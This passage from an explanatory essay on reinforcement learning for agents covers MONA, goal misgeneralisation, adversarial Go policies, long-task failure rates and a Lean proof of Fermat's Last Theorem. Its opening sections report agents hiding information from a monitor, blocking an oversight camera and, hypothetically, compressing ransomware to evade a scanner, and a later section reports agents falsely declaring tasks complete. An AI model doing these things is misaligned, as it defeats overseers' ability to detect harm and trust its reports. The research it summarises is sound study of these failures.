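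The monitor wasn't the reason for the secrecy. In one run, the researchers accidentally rewarded mentions of nationality, and the model still hid the nationality in its tone. They suspect the model already avoided the subject before this training. Even so, the experiment shows that ordinary RL can teach a model to pass itself information that a monitor doesn't notice.

The third experiment used a simple grid on which an agent earned a point for pushing a box into a hole. A camera was supposed to end the episode after the first box. Agents with a long planning horizon pushed one box in front of the camera to block it, then pushed both into the hole. The fully short-sighted agent did the job properly if the judge's estimates were accurate. With noisier estimates, agents needed to look somewhat further ahead, but they still did well over a range of horizons without blocking the camera.

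MONA loses these benefits if approval depends on outcomes. The researchers tested this on the loan task by letting an unchanging copy of the model make the decision and using the result as the approval. The agent again learned to hide nationality in its tone, because the copy responded to that signal.

A drawback of MONA is that the agent won't learn good strategies that the judge can't recognise. Farquhar and colleagues use the example of Move 37, which DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo played against the champion Lee Sedol in 2016. It looked like a blunder to top players but turned out to be brilliant. A MONA agent probably wouldn't have learned it. Similarly, giving away coffee in a shop might attract enough people to double the sales of cake, but the agent won't learn to do this if the judge sees only the cost of the coffee.

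MONA also can't prevent hacks that take a single step, such as flattering a user who rates the answer. The judge must be able to assess each step, which is hard for a step like signing a ten-year lease. In 2025, Farquhar and colleagues advised against using MONA yet, since developers could still detect most hacks and limit the damage. Their language-model experiments had only two steps per episode, so they provide little evidence of how MONA would perform over thousands.

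### Are final outcomes harder to fake?

One could instead respond to this cheating by rewarding only the final outcome. An agent may win over a judge with a clever plan, but it can't raise its bank balance that way. Measuring profit over three years would also reveal the harm from the price rise that looked good after a month. The Qwen Team similarly argues for learning from users, whom it considers the most faithful judges because the goal is theirs and they know whether the work was useful. Training on user feedback raised its model's score on one private benchmark by 13.3 percentage points.

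Knowing the consequences can also help a human judge. Farquhar and colleagues cite a 2025 proposal by Liang and others to discourage flattery by showing raters a simulation of what happens if someone follows the advice. In Go, the final result made Move 37 learnable.

But Go's rules define both winning and the permitted ways to win, whereas a shop can make a real profit through fraud. Farquhar and colleagues imagine an agent being trained to earn money with a computer. It discovers that it can send ransomware, which locks victims' files until they pay. A scanner might catch the malicious code, but if the developers then penalise the agent for each alarm, it may learn to compress the code so that the scanner misses it. A longer task gives the agent more time to find such methods and more chances to interfere with whatever measures the result. Some agents running simulated businesses have already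 misbehaved for profit, as a later section describes.

An outcome is therefore a safe reward only if the agent can't influence how it is measured and it includes the harms people care about. A win in chess meets both conditions, while a shop's bank balance may meet the first but not the second. A shop owner could still use profit to check the judge. If the judge approved most decisions and the shop lost money anyway, the owner would know to look for mistakes in the judge's reasoning. OpenAI similarly used wins in Dota 2 to notice an improvement that its hand-made rewards had missed.

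This compromise reintroduces some influence from outcomes, because the owner will change the judge after seeing results. Farquhar and colleagues describe a range of options, from a judge who only predicts to one who watches the full result. They expect that relying more on outcomes will raise measured rewards and reduce safety, but they leave finding the best balance in a realistic setting to future work.

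## Does what an agent learns in training carry over to new settings?

An agent that has mastered a simulated shop can fail in three ways when it runs a different one, with other customers, suppliers and rivals. It may lack the skill to run the new shop. It may run the shop competently but pursue a goal that only coincided with the owner's during training. Or it may do well while everyone behaves normally, then fail when someone looks for a weakness. Researchers demonstrated all three failures in games, where they could control exactly what changed between training and test.

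### Skills that fit only the training levels

In 2018, researchers usually tested a game-playing agent on the same levels it had trained on, which can't distinguish skill from memory. *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (Cobbe, Klimov and colleagues, 2018) introduced CoinRun, a simple platform game built to tell the two apart. Its levels are *procedurally generated*, meaning a program builds each one from a random number, so the researchers could make as many as they liked and keep some back for testing. The agent starts at the far left and has to get past monsters and other obstacles to reach a coin at the far right, which is the only reward.

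The researchers trained nine agents for 256 million steps each. Eight trained on fixed sets of 100 to 16,000 levels, and the ninth got a new level in every episode. Agents trained on fewer than 4,000 levels did substantially worse on unseen levels than on their training levels, and the gap was still noticeable at 16,000. The ninth agent encountered about two million levels and did best.

No attempt lasts more than 1,000 steps, so an agent with 100 levels plays each of them at least 2,560 times on average. By then, jumping at the 43rd step may earn as much reward as jumping because a monster is ahead, so the agent may have no incentive to watch for monsters. Replacing some of the agent's actions with random ones during training improved its results on new levels, probably because a memorised sequence stops working once a few moves go wrong. A larger network also helped, as did covering random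 parts of the image.

This was a mild test, since the new levels came from the same program as the old ones. DeepMind had hoped that practice in one game would help its early Atari agent with others. Instead, training on one game usually made it harder to learn another, according to Ord's essay for Oxford's AI Governance Initiative. DeepMind's method was general, but it produced agents that each specialized in one game. One likely reason is that an agent uses the same network parameters for both games, so a change that helps in one can undo what it learned in the other.

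### The right skill, the wrong goal

In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained agents on CoinRun, a game in which the coin always lies at the right-hand end of the level, then tested them with the coin in random places. The agents still dodged the obstacles, but they generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level.

The reward was correct and came only from the coin. But in every training level, running to the end earned exactly as much as seeking the coin, so training could not favour one over the other. Langosco and colleagues suggest that agents tend to pick up whichever goal is easier to learn, and "go right" is simpler than recognising a coin.

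To say that an agent has the wrong goal, one has to show that it has a goal at all. Langosco and colleagues compare two explanations of its behavior τ:

$$\sum_R p(\tau\mid R)\,\eta(R) \;>\; \sum_d p(\tau\mid d)\,\eta(d)$$

The left side is the probability of this behavior if the agent pursues some reward R. The right side is its probability under an arbitrary policy d with no particular aim, and η gives the prior weight of each possibility. If the left side is larger and the agent still earns little of the intended reward, it has misgeneralised its goal. An agent that leaps over every monster and then stops at the far wall would meet this test. The researchers could calculate both sides exactly only in a small grid world.

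A score alone can hide the problem. In *CoinRun* (2023), a replication, the trained agent got the randomly placed coin in 59.13% of levels, compared with 55.50% for a baseline agent. The trained agent ran past coins it could have taken, so the paper suggests that its small lead may have come from avoiding monsters and lava.

More varied training helps, and sometimes only a little variety is needed. Langosco and colleagues found a large improvement when just 2% of training levels had a randomly placed coin. In another replication, *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), agents trained with the coin anywhere in the last fifth of the level learned to find it anywhere. Mazes needed more variety. Agents trained with cheese near the top right corner kept heading for the corner until the researchers spread the cheese over quite a large area.

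Training also has to vary in the right ways, and the designer may not know in advance which ways matter. In another maze, the agent learned to reach a yellow line, but its training didn't distinguish between seeking the colour and seeking the shape. When it then had to choose between a yellow gem and a red line, it chose the gem 89% of the time.

The experiment most like running a business involved keys and chests. Each chest the agent opened earned it a reward and used up a key, and in training there were twice as many chests as keys. When the researchers reversed the ratio, the agent often collected all the keys before opening the remaining chests, although the spare keys were worthless. Similarly, an agent trained in shops where stock is always short might keep stockpiling when supplies are plentiful.

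An owner can tell a language-model agent its goal in words, which removes some of this ambiguity. But models still cheated when METR asked them not to, so stating a goal doesn't guarantee that the agent will pursue it.

### Weaknesses that only an opponent finds

By 2022, Go programs had played millions of games against themselves and beaten the best humans. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) used RL to train an opponent solely to beat a fixed copy of KataGo, a leading open-source program. The opponent won more than 97% of its games, even when KataGo searched deeply enough to play at a superhuman level.

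The opponent played Go so poorly that human amateurs could beat it. It won by luring KataGo into building a ring of stones around a small group, then surrounding the ring. KataGo didn't recognise the danger until it was too late to save the stones. One of the researchers, a strong amateur, learned the trick from the game records and used it without a computer's help to win more than 90% of his games against a top-ranked KataGo bot.

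In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested three defences: training programs on positions from the attack, alternating between training attackers and defenders, and using a different type of network. Some of these programs resisted the known attacks, but none withstood a newly trained attacker. Most of the successful new attacks were variations on the ring.

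Self-play seldom produces such positions, because a strong player has no reason to build them. AlphaStar's league included exploiter agents to find them, but these could find only the weaknesses they happened to look for. A shop's customers have a motive to look for weaknesses in the agent serving them, and if one finds a form of complaint that always gets a refund, others can copy it, however well the agent has handled ordinary customers.

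### From simulation to the real world

Developers often have to train an agent in simulation because practice in the real world is slow or dangerous. Every simulator is somewhat wrong, and an agent that trains in one long enough adapts to its errors. Suppose a simulated shop sells 5% fewer items when it raises prices by 10%. Its revenue goes up by 4.5%, so the agent learns to raise prices. If the real shop sells 20% fewer items after the same increase, its revenue falls by 12%.

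The usual remedy, *domain randomisation*, varies the simulator during training:

$$\max_\pi\ \mathbb{E}_{\xi\sim P}\left[G(\pi,\xi)\right]$$

ξ stands for the simulator's settings, such as friction, lighting or customers' response to prices. The designer draws new settings from a range P for each episode, and the agent maximises its average return G over all of them. If the real values lie within that range, the real world is one more variation. A policy that uses past observations can also learn to identify which variation it is in, for instance by raising one price slightly and watching sales before it changes the rest.

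If the simulator's settings vary over too narrow a range, they may leave out real conditions, while too wide a range makes the task harder and can teach the agent to be overcautious. Randomisation also covers only what the designer thought to vary. Practising with many levels of demand doesn't prepare an agent for a rival opening across the street if that never happened in the simulator.

Techno-Science's *Este robô aprendeu em 150 000 mundos virtuais antes de agir* describes FetchMan, a system that teaches a humanoid robot to walk to an object and grasp it. The system first learned by imitating synthetic demonstrations. When adding more of them brought little improvement, it practised with RL. Its training covered more than 150,000 simulated scenes with different starting positions and targets. The developers then used it to control a real robot without further training, and it succeeded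 in 73.3% of attempts in scenes it had not encountered before.

Success in simulation without such variety is weaker evidence that a skill will carry over to new settings. The Decoder's *Nvidia research shows robots that train themselves through AI coding agents* reports that three coding agents each had to develop a way for a robot to push a T-shaped block into position. All three succeeded in simulation, but two failed on the real robot. The researchers blamed friction, the movement of the block and the robot's dynamics. After a robotics conference in November 2026, ChinaTalk's *Robots Still Suck* concluded that robots able to do tasks nobody had specifically programmed were still a long way off.

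### Does RL make language models broader?

A language model begins RL with much broader abilities than a robot or an Atari agent, but Ord conjectures that RL does little to broaden them further. He argues that a model picks up thousands of subjects in pretraining that its developers never had in mind, which is why early GPT models kept surprising even the people who released them. RL covers only the tasks that developers choose, and its rewards carry little information. He therefore expects RL to produce deep skill in the chosen areas and fewer surprises elsewhere. His example is DeepMind's Go program, which surpassed every human at Go but could not play even tic-tac-toe.

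Compared with supervised fine-tuning, however, RL can generalise well. In *SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes* (2025), Chu, Zhai and colleagues trained a model with each method, then changed the rules of the task. In one test, the model learned to navigate a city with compass directions, then had to use "left" and "right" instead. RL training raised its accuracy under the new rule from 80.8% to 91.8%, while supervised fine-tuning lowered it to 1.3%. The model still needed some fine-tuning before RL to give answers in a usable format. This is encouraging for a shop whose supplier changes its order form, but Ord's conjecture concerns transfer between entirely different areas.

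Researchers also disagree about whether RL can add abilities that the original model lacked. In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?* (2025), Yue, Chen and colleagues gave models many attempts at each problem. The original models eventually solved more problems than the RL-trained versions, which suggests that RL had mainly made the models more likely to produce solutions they could already reach. In *ProRL* (2025), Liu, Diao and colleagues trained for longer on a wider mix of tasks, and their model solved some problems that the original model could not solve in any number of attempts.

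Both results are compatible with some transfer, such as the gain Cheng and colleagues found on the planning task BoxNet after training on mathematics. A strategy such as checking each step can be useful in many areas, so strengthening it in one can help in another. This transfer still depends on what the agent learned in pretraining.

Robots are a harder test, because training on text gives little practice in moving an arm. Ilie, Freeman and Troy found in August 2025 that Claude Opus 4.1, working on its own, got stuck trying to connect to a robot dog. By November 2026, Anthropic was reporting that Claude Fable 5.2 controlled physical robots much better than earlier Claude models, even on tasks it was not explicitly trained for. In the announcement, quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's newsletter thezvi, Anthropic mentions solving a puzzle cube and unscrewing a bottle cap.

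Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* reports that the model scored 64.9% on RoboDojo, a benchmark with a simulated two-armed robot, compared with 27.6% for its predecessor, Fable 5.1, and 29.8% for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. This is evidence against a strict version of Ord's conjecture, but it doesn't isolate the effect of RL, because a new model may also differ in its pretraining. Even if Fable 5.2 wasn't trained on these particular tasks, it may have been trained on related ones. GPT-6 Astra came within five points of Fable 5.2 on one of the software tests in the same comparison but scored less than half as much on RoboDojo, so skill at programming evidently doesn't automatically carry over to robots.

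*Claude plays robotics* (Berman, Ilie and colleagues, 2026), an earlier study for Anthropic, gives a better idea of what transfers. It tested general-purpose language models with several ways of controlling a robot. When the models controlled a simulated arm's movements directly, they completed between 0 and 5.5% of kitchen tasks, such as putting a plate on a stove. They did far better when they could instruct a separate network with robotics training, though the pair still did worse overall than that network alone.

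The study also included a pinball-like game that no model had seen before. In this game and in balancing a pendulum, older and newer models mostly did about equally well on their first attempt, but the newer ones improved more on later attempts. Part of what carried over was an ability to learn from results. That could be more useful in a new shop than any particular habit from training, provided the shop can afford the early mistakes.

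### Unfamiliar software

Vysotskyi, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Running the Gauntlet*, tested agents in five professional applications that benchmarks seldom cover: a video editor, a workflow builder, a 3D modeller, a flight analyser and a circuit designer. Each ran in a web browser and had 20 automatically scored tasks. The tasks relied heavily on vision and required agents to follow events over time, understand graphics or reason about three-dimensional objects. The best agent completed 19.1% of the tasks, while people without expertise in the applications completed more than 80%.

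The human participants' results show that the tasks didn't require professional knowledge. The reason the agents failed is less clear, because the researchers chose both unfamiliar applications and little-tested abilities. For example, an agent that can't judge depth in a picture would fail even in a familiar 3D program. Separating the causes would require testing the same visual problems in programs that agents already use well.

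The tests also date from June 2026, and agents have improved since. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model scored 72.6% on a test of general computer use, compared with 65.7% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. That 6.9-point gain is small compared with a gap of 60 points, though newer models may have gained more on visual tasks.

### Unfamiliar games: ARC-AGI-3

ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark from the ARC Prize Foundation, consists of small turn-based puzzle games without instructions. The agent has to work out the controls, the rules and even the aim by trying things. People can solve all of the games. The score also depends on how many actions the agent uses, as The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* explains. For each completed level it is

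$$\min\left(1,\ \left(\frac{\text{human actions}}{\text{agent's actions}}\right)^2\right)$$

If a person needs 10 actions and the agent needs 100, the agent gets 1% for that level. Later levels count for more. When the benchmark came out in March 2026, every leading model scored below 1%.

Later that year, OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra scored 99.9% with OpenAI's own harness and two changed settings. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports the same score from the foundation's own tests with a harness that uses OpenAI's memory features. With the foundation's standard harness, the best score was 62.7%.

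OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) compares GPT-5.6 Sol's performance under two harnesses. The standard harness carried forward only the notes the model chose to write and discarded its private reasoning after every action, so the model had to work out the game again each turn. It also dropped the oldest moves once the history exceeded 175,000 characters. The other harness also preserved the model's reasoning between requests and condensed long histories into summaries. Changing both settings raised the model's score on the public games from 13.3% to 38.3%. OpenAI estimates that the average human tester scored 48%.

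| Model and games | Standard harness | With the developer's memory features |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol, public games | 13.3% | 38.3% |
| GPT-6 Astra, semi-private games, best result | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| GPT-6 Astra, semi-private games, no extended reasoning | 35.2% | 96.7% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 79% | 97.7% |

The gap for GPT-6 Astra shows that much of its difficulty was in retaining what it had learned. The model was the same in both tests, and neither harness told it anything about the games. It did much better with the memory features and no extended reasoning than at full effort in the standard harness. Fable 5.2's results, which the newsletter thezvi reports, suggest that newer models can rely more on their own notes.

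The standard harness gives a common basis for comparing models, while the higher score is closer to what an owner would get, since these features are available to any customer. Mixing the two kinds of score is misleading. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* acknowledges that the outlet's own coverage had compared GPT-6 Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, which came from the standard harness.

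A harness can also contain the solution, in which case a high score would not be evidence of transfer. In a test with Duke University, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 97.1% on a known game with a harness hand-built for it, and 0% on an unfamiliar game. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* reports that François Chollet, a co-founder of ARC Prize, objects to harnesses that include knowledge of the benchmark but accepts general settings that nobody developed for it.

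GPT-6 Astra also learned the games quickly. At its highest reasoning setting and with the memory features, it used fewer actions than the median successful human on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. It wrote compact notes on where objects were and what each control did, then planned whole sequences of moves. The Atari agent had to start again with each game, so GPT-6 Astra's results are the clearest evidence here that an agent can master something new without retraining.

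However, ARC Prize points out that the games have fixed rules and definite goals, and the same action always has the same effect. A shop has none of these properties. The games also wait for the player. *AI for Games in the Foundation Model Era* (2026) reports a test on 100 generated minigames in which GPT-6 Astra passed 75.0% when the game paused for it to think, but only 9.0% in real time. Agents that were allowed to write code avoided this problem by writing programs to play for them.

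In a comparison from the same survey, small agents trained with PPO ranked ahead of the general vision-language models on 14 of 16 Atari games, played in 30-second windows. A specialized agent can still be the better choice for fast, repetitive work that stays the same.

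## Why do agents that are good at single steps fail at long tasks?

Even in a familiar setting, an agent that rarely makes mistakes can fail at a long task, because a long task has more steps where it could make one. Suppose an agent running a shop gets each step right 99% of the time, and a single mistake ruins the month. It gets through 100 steps without a mistake 37% of the time (0.99 to the power of 100), and through 1,000 steps about once in 23,000 attempts.

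### When mistakes can be repaired

In a real shop, the agent can put many mistakes right, such as the double order of cola. Let e be the chance of a mistake at each step, and c the share of mistakes that the agent catches and repairs in time. Its chance of success over n steps is then

$$P = \left(1 - e(1-c)\right)^n$$

| Mistakes repaired (e = 1%) | Success over 100 steps | Success over 1,000 steps | Length at which success falls to 50% |
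|---|---|---|---|
| None | 37% | 0.004% | 69 steps |
| 90% | 90% | 37% | 693 steps |
| 99% | 99% | 90% | 6,931 steps |

An agent that repairs nine out of ten of its mistakes can take on tasks ten times as long, just as it could if it made a tenth as many mistakes.

However, a poor review can add more errors than it fixes. Suppose an agent gets 1% of its steps wrong. If its review repairs 90% of those mistakes but also spoils 1% of the correct steps, the error rate rises to about 1.1%. Chen and colleagues report that models don't reliably improve their reasoning by correcting themselves unless they have something external to check it against, such as a test result.

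### A half-life for agents

Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, applied this kind of arithmetic to METR's time horizons. He proposed that an agent has a constant chance of failing in each minute that a person would need for the task. Its success rate then halves at regular intervals, like the amount of a radioactive substance:

$$P(t) = 2^{-t/T_{50}}, \qquad T_p = T_{50}\,\frac{\ln p}{\ln 0.5}$$

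Here t is the length of the task in human working time, T₅₀ is the time horizon at 50% success, and T_p is the horizon at success rate p. An agent with a two-hour horizon at 50% would have a horizon of 39 minutes at 80% and less than two minutes at 99%. Under this model, an agent with a 50% chance of completing one day's work has only a 25% chance of completing two such days in a row.

A constant risk of failure would make sense if long tasks consisted of many subtasks and failing any one of them meant failing the whole task. It would also suggest that agents are bad at recovering from mistakes.

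The constant-risk model fitted the early data fairly well. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a 50% horizon of 59 minutes, which implies an 80% horizon of 19 minutes, and METR measured 15. But *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* reports that 80% horizons are generally four to six times shorter than 50% horizons, while the model implies about three times.

Claude Opus 4.5 fits Ord's model much worse. METR first measured its horizon at 4 hours 49 minutes at 50% success but only 27 minutes at 80%, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours*. Ord's model predicts 93 minutes at 80%.

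Noise could explain part of the difference, because the tests included few long tasks. METR gave the first figure a 95% confidence interval of 110 to 1,268 minutes, and later re-measured it at 320 minutes on a larger set of tasks. Even the bottom of that interval implies 35 minutes at 80% success, which is longer than the 27-minute figure, though that figure is uncertain too.

The tasks may also differ in risk. Suppose Opus 4.5 has a half-life of 18 hours on 60% of tasks and 30 minutes on the other 40%. Its overall success rate would then be 80% on 27-minute tasks and 50% on tasks of 4 hours 49 minutes, which matches METR's measurements. Ord's model could therefore hold for each task but not for the collection as a whole, a possibility he mentions in a footnote.

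### Does the risk fall as a task goes on?

Hamilton (2026) tried a more flexible formula, the Weibull curve, in which the risk of failure can change during a task:

$$P(t) = e^{-(t/s)^{\kappa}}$$

The parameter s sets the time scale. If κ is 1, the risk of failure is constant, as in Ord's model. If κ is below 1, the risk falls as the task goes on, and if it is above 1, the risk rises. Hamilton found κ below 1 for every AI model, mostly between 0.6 and 0.9 for the best ones, and about 0.37 for people. He suggested that people who understand a task well enough to get through the first few minutes rarely fail later.

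This persuaded Ord to give up the constant-risk model in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*. He puts the typical κ for agents at about 0.6, which would give Opus 4.5 a horizon of 44 minutes at 80% reliability, still longer than the 27 minutes METR measured. At 99% reliability, the horizon would be about 15 seconds, compared with four minutes under a constant risk. METR's own curve fits the data about as well as the Weibull curve but gives a 99% horizon about 20 times longer, so nobody knows how long a task these agents can complete with 99% reliability.

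Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, proves that such curves can't show whether the risk falls during a task. A mix of easy and hard tasks, each with a constant risk, can produce the same curve, as in the example of the two half-lives, and the risk could even rise within every task.

Repeated attempts at the same task give more information about whether an agent's risk of failure changes as it works. If an agent attempts a one-hour task twice and its risk is constant, the chance that both attempts succeed should equal the chance that it succeeds at a single two-hour task. If the risk falls over time, the chance that both succeed should be lower, because the second attempt repeats the riskier first hour. If the risk rises, the chance should be higher.

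Zhao applied this test to two sets of METR's data and found no clear evidence of a falling risk for any model. For the typical leading model, two attempts at a task both succeeded about as often as one attempt at a task only 1.3 or 1.4 times as long, which points to a rising risk. But this interpretation assumes that a two-hour task is like a one-hour task that continues for another hour, and long tasks may be harder from the start. In the newer data, the evidence for a rising risk disappeared when Zhao used only tasks that METR had timed with people.

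*How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (2026) tests this more directly by making the same tasks longer, using 10,664 runs. In 28 of 36 combinations of model and task, success fell by a roughly constant proportion with each added step, as it would if every step carried the same risk of failure. The other eight showed a threshold or cliff, with strong models staying nearly perfect up to a certain length and then failing. The type of task mattered almost as much as the model, so an agent's record at bookkeeping may not predict how long it can manage a supplier negotiation.

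### Mistakes that lead to more mistakes

An agent may become more likely to make mistakes during a long task because its earlier mistakes remain in the text it reads before each step. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) investigated this in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*. To test execution separately from planning and knowledge, they gave the models both the plan and the facts. Each model received a list of words with a number for each. On every turn, the researchers named some of the words, and the model had to look up their numbers and add them to a running total.

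Larger models kept the running total correct for many more turns, even when smaller ones were almost perfect on a single turn. Accuracy per turn also fell as the task went on. To find out why, the researchers replaced the record of earlier turns with invented records containing a chosen share of errors. The more errors the record contained, the more often the model got the next turn wrong, an effect they call *self-conditioning*. Accuracy fell somewhat even when the record had no errors, so the length of the text was a separate cause.

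Letting models reason before each answer largely removed self-conditioning, but making them larger didn't. This is probably because a model trained to continue text tends to continue a record full of errors with more errors, while a model that reasons first works out the answer afresh. Reasoning also let models carry out far more steps in a single turn, with GPT-5 completing more than 1,000.

The simple formula at the start of this section assumes that steps are independent, so it overestimates how well an agent affected in this way will do. How the agent repairs a mistake also matters. Cancelling the second cola order fixes the stock, but the wrong order stays in the agent's record unless the harness removes it.

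### What an agent loses along the way

A harness that removes text may remove something the agent needs. Chen and colleagues distinguish *context*, how much text a model can process at once, from *memory*, whether information remains available later. A model with a huge context has no lasting memory if every session starts from nothing. A harness can keep a model with a small context working through a very long task by repeatedly shortening the record, though this risks introducing errors.

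Keeping the full history loses the least information, but the model has to find the relevant line in a growing amount of text. It also costs more, because the harness resends the whole history at every step. In one set of three-hour tests, the third hour accounted for 51% of the spending and the first for 18%, at list prices without discounts for repeated text.

A summary takes less computation to process, but whoever writes it must guess what will matter later. Suppose a supplier offers the shop a discount that ends after one late payment. In April the agent summarizes this as "discount agreed", and in June it pays late and loses the discount. Repeated summaries make the problem worse. If each one has a 95% chance of preserving a given detail, the detail has only a 36% chance of surviving 20 summaries.

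An agent can keep the supplier's exact words in a file indefinitely, but it must first write the right things down. It must also realise in June that it should open the file, and notice if information that was right in April is now out of date. Agents that share files also need to know what the others have changed.

### Benchmarks that last for hours

*UltraHorizon* (2025) tests some of these abilities by having agents explore simulated environments and work out hidden rules. Runs in the standard version averaged more than 35,000 tokens and 60 tool calls, and the largest version took more than 200,000 tokens and 400 calls. People scored higher than the agents. The paper attributes the agents' failures to gaps in basic abilities and to "in-context locking", in which an agent sticks with an early assumption despite later evidence. Allowing more steps did not solve the problem.

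*Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested 17 models on 46 tasks, such as repairing a program that detects heatwaves in climate data. The models worked by typing commands. The average run took 239 turns and 89 minutes, and the time limit was usually 90 minutes. A task counted as solved if the agent earned at least 95% of the available points. The best model, Grok 4.5, solved 28.3% of the tasks, and the models solved 6.4% on average.

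In 79% of the unsolved runs, the agent was still working when time ran out. Most of these runs were far from finished, with average scores of 10% to 35% depending on the model. The usual cause of failure was therefore probably slow work rather than the single fatal mistake in Ord's explanation. In another 19%, the agent stopped on its own. Fourteen of those runs had already earned at least three quarters of the points, but the agent hadn't found the remaining faults.

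The researchers then corrected faults in the tests, added 31 tasks and doubled the time limit to three hours. Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench 2.0*, report that GPT-6 Astra solved 37 of the 77 tasks, or 48.1%, and GPT-5.6 Sol solved 32. Much of this apparent progress comes from the new tasks:

| Type of task | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|
| 30 new tasks with examples of correct results | 24 solved | 18 solved |
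| 47 other tasks | 13 solved | 14 solved |

In the 30 new tasks, the agent had to write a program that behaved like an existing one it could not see. It received six examples of correct behavior to check its work against, and graders tested the program on three others. By contrast, 12 of the 24 tasks that no model solved involved finding and repairing faults in an analysis. In the original version of such tasks, the visible tests covered only simple cases, while most of the points depended on harder, hidden ones.

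This pattern suggests that agents do better when they can check their own work, although the two groups of tasks also differed in other ways. Examples were not enough for weaker models, since no model apart from these two solved more than nine of the 30.

The agents were bad at judging whether they had finished. GPT-6 Astra typically first declared a task complete after seven minutes. The harness checked every declaration and made the agent continue if the task wasn't complete. On tasks it never solved, GPT-6 Astra declared success 24 times on average. Across all models, 92% of declarations came from runs that never passed. Telling an agent that a large piece of work contains an error evidently doesn't help much if the agent can't find the error.

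More time did help. About 42% of solutions came after the first hour, and unsolved runs generally kept gaining points. Only 65 of about 1,145 runs ended with a score clearly below one they had reached earlier, mostly in games and puzzles, where a bad move can destroy previous progress.

### Eleven days on Fermat's Last Theorem

In August 2026, Claude completed a far longer project, writing a complete proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. The theorem is that no positive whole numbers satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is a whole number greater than 2. Andrew Wiles published a proof in 1995. Anthropic reports that Claude finished in 11 days, with 13 million lines of Lean and 29,500 intermediate theorems.

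Dozens of Claude agents worked in parallel, so no single agent worked alone for all that time. People occasionally told them which parts to prioritise. According to Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean*, the people wrote no mathematics and only one line of Lean, which stated the goal.

Without checks, small errors would have ruined such a project. If each theorem had a 99.99% chance of being right, there would be only about a 5% chance that all 29,511 in the final count were right. But Lean rejects a faulty proof, so an agent can try again before anyone builds on it. The same method would help the shop agent that gets 99% of its steps right. If the owner divided the agent's 100 steps into ten pieces, had a perfect check on each, and allowed three attempts per piece, the agent's chance of success would rise from 37% to 99%, and it would need only about 11 extra steps on average.

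The first attempts at the theorem failed, even though the agents were also writing Lean. They lost track of the state of the project and stopped working together effectively. The project succeeded after Anthropic switched to Prove2Me. DAPLab (2026), a group at Columbia University, describes this platform as a single tree of mathematical statements linked by Lean proofs. The platform showed the agents which theorems still needed proofs and let them search for earlier results, so no agent had to keep the whole project in its context.

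Lean also can't be used to check whether a theorem is worth proving, and it can't alert an agent that is trying to prove something false. Other agents usually reviewed each statement before anyone tried to prove it. On the last day, one reviewer approved a false statement, but before anyone started on a proof, another reviewer calculated a case that the first had only argued about and found a counterexample.

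The proof is correct, but it would be hard to maintain because qualities that nobody checked turned out worse. In an assessment written at Anthropic's request, Claude reported that about a fifth of the lines in the proof files were exact copies of material elsewhere in the project. After one software update, 19% of the files needed individual repairs.

The agents also had a known route to follow. Kevin Buzzard, who leads a human project to formalise the theorem, wrote that the result "adds nothing" to the early literature on the proof, according to The Next Web's *The man paid to prove Fermat by hand says Claude did it*. He still emphasised the achievement of formalising thousands of pages in 11 days. The run produced about six billion output tokens, which would cost $300,000 at the price of Claude Fable 5.1, a comparable model.

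The project shows that agents can complete very long tasks if they can divide the work into small pieces, check each one and keep a reliable record of the whole. It doesn't show that checking matters most, because the failed attempts also had Lean, and the successful one combined Lean with a better record. To separate the effects of checking and record-keeping, researchers would have to run the same project with and without each.

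An agent running a shop has fewer such checks. It can compare an invoice with an order or count the cans on a shelf, and repeat the work if the numbers don't match. But it can't verify a decision to sign a ten-year lease the way Lean verifies a proof, and a bad lease is much harder to undo than a failed proof attempt.

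## Can an agent learn on the job, where mistakes cannot be reset?

An agent that signs a bad lease could learn from the mistake and choose better next time. But a real shop can't be reset, and its owner pays for every experiment the agent runs.

### What changes when practice is real

An agent that cannot restart after a failure has to judge risks differently. Suppose a shop is offered a deal once a year that doubles its cash with a probability of 60% and bankrupts it otherwise. Each deal multiplies the cash by 1.2 on average, so an agent that maximises its average return over many episodes will always accept. After ten deals, the average across all episodes is 6.2 times the starting cash, but only 0.6% of the shops are still open. The average is high because those few shops have grown enormously, but an owner with one shop will almost certainly lose everything.

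Learning from real experience is also slow. Suppose 100 people visit the shop each day and 20% of them buy coffee. To have an 80% chance of detecting that a higher price lowers this share to 18%, the agent must observe about 6,000 visitors at each price. Testing both prices takes four months, and the season will have changed by then. If the higher price is a mistake, the shop earns less for two of those months.

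Dulac-Arnold, Mankowitz and Hester (2019), in *Challenges of Real-World Reinforcement Learning*, point out that many real systems have no simulator, so the agent has to do all its exploring on the system itself. They list nine challenges:

- learning from little experience
- delays in sensing, acting or receiving rewards
- large numbers of inputs and possible actions
- safety limits that the agent must rarely or never break
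- hidden or changing conditions
- several goals, or badly specified ones
- the need to act quickly
- learning from old records
- explaining decisions to the people in charge

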